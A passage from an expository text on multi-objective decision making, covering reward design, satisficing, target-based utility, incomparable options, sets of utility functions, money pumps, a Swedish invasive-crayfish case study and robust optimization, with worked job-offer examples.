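The objection to weighted sums is correct, but a single reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum. The relief agency could give the plane's program no reward until the last flight, and then a reward equal to the product of the villages' totals. Maximizing the expected reward would then maximize average utility, and if there were only one flight, the program would choose the split flight. Silver and colleagues' definition allows this, because the environment, which supplies the reward, can respond to everything that has happened so far. Pitis's solution is also a single reward that depends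 on the past.

If two scores can each take any value in a range, no single number can rank every pair of scores by the first and use the second only to break ties. A single number therefore cannot always represent strict priority. This limit matters only for agents that should have strict priorities, and whether agents should have them is disputed.

A single reward can't reproduce the utility of the average either. The expected reward from a coin toss between the two flights is always halfway between their expected rewards, so the toss can tie with both flights but can't be better than both. The product of the average shares does rank the toss above both flights.

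Vamplew and colleagues also point out that animals have separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and pain avoidance. Some brain regions seem to put different rewards on a common scale, but food scores higher on it when the animal is hungry. The researchers take this as evidence against a single objective, though it is equally compatible with one utility function in which the value of food depends on how much the animal has eaten.

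The practical argument for learning about each goal separately applies even if a single reward can represent them all. A self-driving car has to balance travel time, energy use and the risk of harm. If its program learns about each of these separately, the owner can change the balance later without retraining the program from scratch. After an accident, investigators can also see which tradeoff the program made and what it would have done under a different one. The program can still choose using a single utility function.

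## Deciding when no exact tradeoff can be given

A person may be unable or unwilling to say how much progress on one goal would make up for a loss on another. Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, thought this was normal. He argued that people usually have no weights for comparing their goals and don't know how much time or effort it would take to look for better options. He proposed a way of choosing that requires neither the weights nor that knowledge.

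### Good enough on every goal

Simon's method, now known as satisficing, sets an acceptable level *k*ᵢ for each goal. An option that scores *v*ᵢ on goal *i* is satisfactory if

*v*ᵢ ≥ *k*ᵢ for every *i*.

The person looks at the options one at a time and takes the first satisfactory one. The five job offers in the earlier example were A (12,000 a month and 20 days of leave), B (15,000 and 10), C (13,000 and 15), D (11,500 and 18) and E (14,500 and 10). Someone who wants at least 12,500 a month and 12 days of leave takes C without deciding how much pay a day of leave is worth.

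If several options pass, the choice depends on which one the person sees first. With levels of 11,000 and 15 days, offers A, C and D all pass. A person who sees D first takes it and never finds out that A has more pay and more leave.

Simon considers a similar objection about someone selling a house. A seller who finds $15,000 acceptable would still rather get $25,000 than $16,000. But buyers often come one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each offer before the next arrives. Simon shows how such a seller could calculate the best acceptance price if they knew the chances of different offers.

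Suppose the seller gets one offer on each of three days, equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and must sell by the third day. Before the last day, an offer is worth taking only if it exceeds what the seller can expect on average from waiting. On the last day the seller takes whatever comes, which is $15,000 on average, so the acceptance price for the second day is $15,000. Following this rule for the last two days brings in $16,250 on average, so that is the acceptance price for the first day.

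Simon suggests that a person who finds no option that meets the required levels might lower them or look for more options. He once gave students and friends a business problem in which one option could bring either a very large profit or ruin. They were extremely reluctant to stick to the options he allowed and tried to invent safer ones.

None of the five offers meets minimums of 14,000 a month and 15 days of leave. Lowering the minimum leave to 10 days lets in B and E, while lowering the minimum pay to 13,000 a month lets in C. To decide which minimum to lower, the person still has to trade off pay against leave. Like any screening rule, the minimums also exclude options that fall just short, however good they are otherwise.

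Satisficing saves effort. Simon estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game can be played in about 10²⁴ ways. By looking only for a clearly winning position, he needed to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each of the two positions he tried.

### Targets that are themselves uncertain

When results are uncertain, Simon's rule accepts an option only if every possible outcome is satisfactory. A less strict rule picks the option most likely to lead to a satisfactory outcome, which treats reaching the satisfactory levels as an all-or-nothing goal. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, add that people may not know exactly what their target is. For example, many people want to be successful, but few could say which combinations of money, leisure and culture would count as success.

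Choosing the option most likely to meet an uncertain target is the same as maximizing expected utility. Castagnoli and Li Calzi's *Expected Utility Without Utility* (1996) proved this from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Bordley and LiCalzi proved it from Leonard Savage's axioms, in which the probabilities are the agent's own degrees of belief.

The derivation is short. Let *X* be the outcome of a plan and *T* the target, and suppose that learning one tells the agent nothing about the other. Scale the utility function *u* to run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. It then behaves like a cumulative probability, so we can read *u*(*x*) as the chance that outcome *x* is at least as good as the target. The chance that the plan meets the target is

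Σ *P*(*X* = *x*) × *P*(*x* is at least as good as *T*) = Σ *P*(*X* = *x*) *u*(*x*),

which is the plan's expected utility.

For the truck, "food only" had a utility of 0.3 and "medicine only" 0.7. Suppose the agency that pays for the truck will judge the day's work by a standard that the dispatcher doesn't know. There is a 30 percent chance that it will accept "food only" or anything better, a 40 percent chance that it will demand at least "medicine only", and a 30 percent chance that it will demand both. Medicine alone is then enough with a probability of 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. A plan with a 60 percent chance of "medicine only", a 20 percent chance of "food only" and a 20 percent chance of "neither" meets the standard with a probability of

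0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.48,

the same number as its expected utility.

A cautious person's utility for money rises steeply at first and then flattens. On this reading, that shape means that low targets are more likely than high ones, so the first $10,000 is more likely to reach the target than the next $10,000.

The two rules can rank options differently when the target depends on the same events as the outcome. Bordley and LiCalzi discuss investments whose returns matter differently when inflation is high. Suppose high and low inflation are equally likely, and an investor needs a return of 8 percent if inflation is high and 2 percent if it is low. One fund returns 10 percent in high inflation and 4 percent in low inflation, and another does the reverse. Any utility function that depends only on the return rates the funds equally, but the first always meets the target and the second meets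 it half the time.

*Multiattribute Preference Analysis with Performance Targets* compares some decisions with several attributes to a machine with parts in series or in parallel. If a person has to meet two independent targets, as when a machine needs both its parts, the overall utility is *u*₁*u*₂ and the attributes are complements. If meeting either target is enough, the overall utility is *u*₁ + *u*₂ − *u*₁*u*₂ and the attributes are substitutes.

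It may be easier to judge how likely an outcome is to be enough than how much better it is than another. But the dispatcher still has to know whether each outcome is at least as good as each possible target, so someone who can't rank "medicine only" against "food only" can't use the method.

### When neither option seems better

Suppose someone has thought hard about offers A and B and doesn't find either one better. Then the employer offering A raises the pay by 100 a month. The new offer, A+, is clearly better than A, so if A and B were equally good, A+ would also be better than B. Yet the person may find the choice between A+ and B just as hard as before. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. The conclusion is that A is neither better than B, nor worse, nor equally good.

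Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), treats this pattern as the mark of incomparability. In his view, the reasons for each option make it eligible but don't settle the choice, and the person may pick whichever they want. Raz also argues that refusing some comparisons is part of valuing certain things. People who would leave their spouse for a month to take a well-paid job may be indignant if someone offers them the same money just to stay away. This helps explain why people refuse to name a price, though their job choices may still show a pattern of tradeoffs.

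Ruth Chang (2002) accepts that one option may be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to another, but denies that this makes them incomparable. She compares Mozart with Michelangelo, neither of whom seems the more creative artist. Mozart was more creative than a very bad sculptor. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, running from the bad one to Michelangelo. If one small improvement can't turn two comparable artists into incomparable ones, Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. Chang concludes that there is a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". Her argument has the same form as the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, so it may show only that "comparable" is a vague word.

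John Broome thinks that vagueness explains the whole problem. At some levels of pay A is clearly worse than B, and at others it is clearly better. Suppose that at some levels in between, "A is better" and "B is better" were both false. The edges of this range would surely be blurred. Near the upper edge, "B is better" would still be definitely false, but "A is better" would not be. Broome holds that this advantage is enough to make A better, so the edge can't be blurred. Since he finds a sharp edge hard to believe, he concludes that there is no incomparable range, only a range where the question of which is better has no definite answer. Critics such as Erik Carlson deny that an advantage of this kind is enough to make A better.

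### Using many utility functions at once

A single utility function can't fully represent the preferences of an agent who leaves some pairs of options unranked, because the function ranks every pair. In 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann dropped the completeness axiom, which requires an agent to rank every pair, and showed that, under suitable conditions, some utility function matches every preference the agent has. But that function also ranks the pairs the agent doesn't, and its numbers don't show which pairs those are.

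Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok (2004) solved this by using a set of utility functions, which they called 𝒰. If an agent's preferences meet the other axioms, with continuity in a suitable form, there is a set such that

*P* ≽ *Q* exactly when Σ *P*(*x*) *u*(*x*) ≥ Σ *Q*(*x*) *u*(*x*) for every *u* in 𝒰.

The agent prefers one lottery to another only if the functions agree.

For the job offers, suppose each function is pay plus *r* times days of leave, with a different *r* between 250 and 350. Offer A beats B when *r* is above 300, and the improved offer A+ beats B when *r* is above 290. Both thresholds are inside the range, so the functions disagree about whether A beats B and whether A+ beats B, but they all rank A+ above A. Someone who accepts Broome's view can use the same set, treating each rate as one way of making a vague value precise.

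### Two prizes in two boxes

In 2010 Caspar Hare published a puzzle about agents of this kind. In it, you have no preference between two prizes, A and B, and adding a dollar to either doesn't change that. Someone tosses a fair coin to decide which prize goes in which of two closed boxes, then adds a dollar to the right-hand box.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | A | B |
| Right box | B and $1 | A and $1 |

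The right-hand box seems better, because it has the extra dollar and each box is equally likely to hold A or B. But you also know that you would have no preference if you could see inside both boxes, however the coin had landed, so it is unclear why you should have one now.

The rule of Dubra and colleagues favours the right-hand box, which has the extra dollar. Suppose one utility function assigns 10 to A and 0 to B, another assigns 0 to A and 10 to B, and a dollar adds 1 in both. Each function then gives the left-hand box an average of 5 and the right-hand box an average of 6.

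Hare also thinks you should take the dollar. Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield (2014) argue instead that an agent may take either box if it knows it would have no preference between the actual contents. Their principle is harmless for someone who is truly indifferent in every case. It is less convincing when preferences are incomplete, because the two functions rank the boxes differently whichever way the coin lands, but both rank the same box higher on average.

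### The money pump

According to a standard argument, incomplete preferences can cost an agent money. A person who holds offer A+ has no preference between it and B, so they may swap it for B. They also have no preference between B and A, so they may then swap B for A. They end up with the same job they started with, but it pays 100 a month less. A person with cyclic preferences would want to make each swap, while this person is only free to make it. Defenders of completeness still say that rational preferences shouldn't even permit such a loss.

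The main reply is that the person can follow a policy of never choosing an option worse than one they have already turned down. If they have given up A+ for B, they should refuse to swap B for A, because A is worse than A+. The range of rates leads to the same advice, because no single rate justifies both swaps. Swapping A+ for B makes sense only if a day of leave is worth 290 or less, and swapping B for A only if it is worth 300 or more.

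Johan Gustafsson, who wrote a book defending money-pump arguments, objects that only the options still available should matter. Under the policy, two people who both hold B and can both swap it for A may have to act differently because of offers that are now gone. But if someone's preferences don't settle a choice, it isn't obviously irrational to let an earlier choice settle it. Someone who has moved to a new city for one career has a reason not to reconsider every week, even if the other career would have been just as reasonable.

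### A range of tradeoff rates

A range of tradeoff rates may be enough to make the choice, or at least to rule out some options. Suppose the person choosing a job can say only that a day of leave is worth between 150 and 450 in monthly pay.

| Offer | Score at a rate of 150 | Score at a rate of 450 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15,000 | 21,000 |
| B | 16,500 | 19,500 |
| C | 15,250 | 19,750 |
| D | 14,200 | 19,600 |
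| E | 16,000 | 19,000 |

One method is to keep every offer that is best at some rate in the range. That leaves B, which is best below 300, and A, which is best above it. The person then only needs to decide whether a day of leave is worth more than 300.

A more cautious method rules out an offer only if some other offer beats it at every rate. This also keeps C, because C beats A at rates below 200 and beats B at rates above 400. Both methods assume the same rate for every day. If later days might be worth less, C could still be the best offer, which is another reason to keep it.

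Interval dominance is more cautious still, removing an offer only if its highest score is below another offer's lowest. Here it removes nothing, since even E can score 19,000 and no offer is guaranteed to score more than 16,500. It keeps D and E, although A dominates D and B dominates E, because the highest and lowest scores it compares can occur at different rates.

### An invasive crayfish in Sweden

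In November 2012, people found marmorkrebs in Swedish waters and immediately removed twelve. These crayfish reproduce by cloning and can carry diseases that harm native species. A very cold winter may have killed any that remained. Trial fishing the next summer caught none, but experts thought such fishing had only a 10 to 50 percent chance of finding crayfish if they were present.

*Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (Sahlin, Troffaes and Edsman, 2021) compared six responses. An expert scored each from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), assuming it succeeded.

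| Option | Chance of eradication | Harm to wildlife | Duration of harm | Feasibility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I. Only inform the public | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| II. Remove crayfish by fishing | 5–25% | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| III. Drain, remove by hand | 30–50% | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| IV. Drain, dredge and sieve | 40–70% | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| V. Drain, use a biocide | 100% | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| VI. Drain, raise the pH | 70–80% | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

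If crayfish remained, the first two scores fell to 1.

To find the weights, Sahlin and colleagues used a form of swing weighting that accepts a range as an answer. The expert chose between a guaranteed outcome with more harm to wildlife and a gamble that would give either a better outcome or one much harder to carry out. The expert preferred the guaranteed outcome when the chance of the better result was 40 percent and the gamble when it was 65 percent, and didn't have to name an exact point of indifference. This implies that one step on the wildlife scale is worth between 0.7 and 1.2 steps on the feasibility scale. Together, the expert's answers gave cost between 1 and 4 percent of the total weight and each of the other attributes between 25 and 39 percent.

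Sahlin and colleagues then calculated each option's lowest and highest expected utility, letting the prior chance that crayfish were present vary from 10 to 90 percent. Interval dominance ruled out V and VI. The biocide was certain to work, but it did too much harm and was too hard to use.

This first comparison compared one option's result when crayfish were probably present with another's when they were probably absent. Since none of the options affects whether crayfish were already there, Sahlin and colleagues repeated the comparison with the prior chance and the detection rate fixed at the ends of their ranges. This also ruled out option IV, leaving I, II and III. Of these, fishing had the best worst-case result.

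The managers had chosen to do nothing. Sahlin and colleagues say their analysis gives this choice some support, but fishing would have been better. The table supports fishing more strongly than interval dominance does. Doing nothing (I) and fishing (II) have the same scores, but only fishing has any chance of removing the crayfish, so it is better whatever the weights, unless no crayfish are left. Draining and removing by hand (III) can beat fishing only if the chance that crayfish remain is above about 80 percent, even with the weights and success rates most favourable to III.

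No more marmorkrebs had been found in Sweden by the time Sahlin and colleagues wrote. That doesn't show that doing nothing was the right choice, since there may have been none left to remove.

### Policies with several utilities

The same approach works for a sequence of decisions. Marinescu, Razak and Wilson (2012), in *Multi-objective Influence Diagrams*, give each result a list of numbers, one for each objective, instead of a single utility. An influence diagram is a chart of decisions, chance events and the values that depend on them. In their example, someone looking for oil decides whether to run a seismic test and then whether to drill. Four policies remain when the only rule is that more profit and less environmental damage are better:

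| Policy | Expected profit | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| Test; drill unless the result is very poor | 22.5 | 17.56 |
| Drill without testing | 20 | 14.2 |
| Test; drill only if the result is very good | 11 | 12.78 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Marinescu and colleagues then suppose that the person would drill if they knew the hole held a moderate amount of oil, for a profit of 50 and damage of 12. This implies that avoiding a unit of damage is worth at most 50/12, or about 4.2, units of profit to them, though it doesn't give an exact rate. Drilling without testing earns 9 more than the third policy and does 1.42 more damage, which is about 6.3 units of extra profit for each extra unit of damage. This is above the limit of 4.2, so the program can rule out the third policy.

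Larger problems leave far too many policies for a person to review. On random problems with 15 chance events, five decisions and two objectives, the exact method found an average of about 3,600 undominated results. When Marinescu and colleagues kept just enough results to come within 10 percent of every other result on each objective, an average of 87 remained. They report that even a few stated preferences also shorten the list greatly.

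### The worst plausible utility function

If several options remain, an agent can choose the one whose lowest expected utility, over all the plausible utility functions, is highest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization*, write this as

max over *z* of min over *u* in 𝒰 of E[*u*(results of *z*)],

where *z* is a decision. To build the set 𝒰, they ask a person to choose between pairs of lotteries and discard every function that conflicts with an answer. They also assume that the person dislikes the risk of doing badly on both attributes at once. Their program divides the possible results into small triangles and treats utility as flat, though possibly sloping, over each. Finding the worst function for a given decision is then a linear program, which computers solve quickly.

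This rule gives an answer unless options tie, but the answer can depend on the scale. Rescaling a utility function leaves the preferences it represents unchanged, but it can change which function gives an option its lowest score. For example, with rates from 150 to 450 again, the offers can be scored in monthly pay, in days of leave (dividing the first score by the rate), or on a scale from 0 for the lowest pay and least leave on the list to 1 for the highest pay and most leave.

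| Offer | Lowest score in pay | Lowest score in days | Lowest score from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15,000 | 46.7 | 0.40 |
| B | 16,500 | 43.3 | 0.44 |
| C | 15,250 | 43.9 | 0.45 |

The best offer is B on the first scale, A on the second and C on the third, though the range of preferences is the same. Wu and colleagues use the common 0-to-1 scale, but the result then depends on which outcomes are set to 0 and 1.

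In *Preference elicitation and robust optimization with multi-attribute quasi-concave choice functions*, Haskell, Huang and Xu (2018) instead measure each option's gain over a benchmark and choose the option whose smallest gain is largest. If D is the person's present job and serves as the benchmark, the smallest gains in monthly pay are 800 for A, 150 for C and −100 for B, so the person should take A. A benchmark suits someone who mainly wants to avoid ending up worse off than now.

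Haskell and colleagues also apply the method to groups that can't agree on a utility function. Each option's value is then its utility to the member who likes it least. This protects every member from a choice that suits only the others, but it can let one person with unusual preferences decide for everyone.
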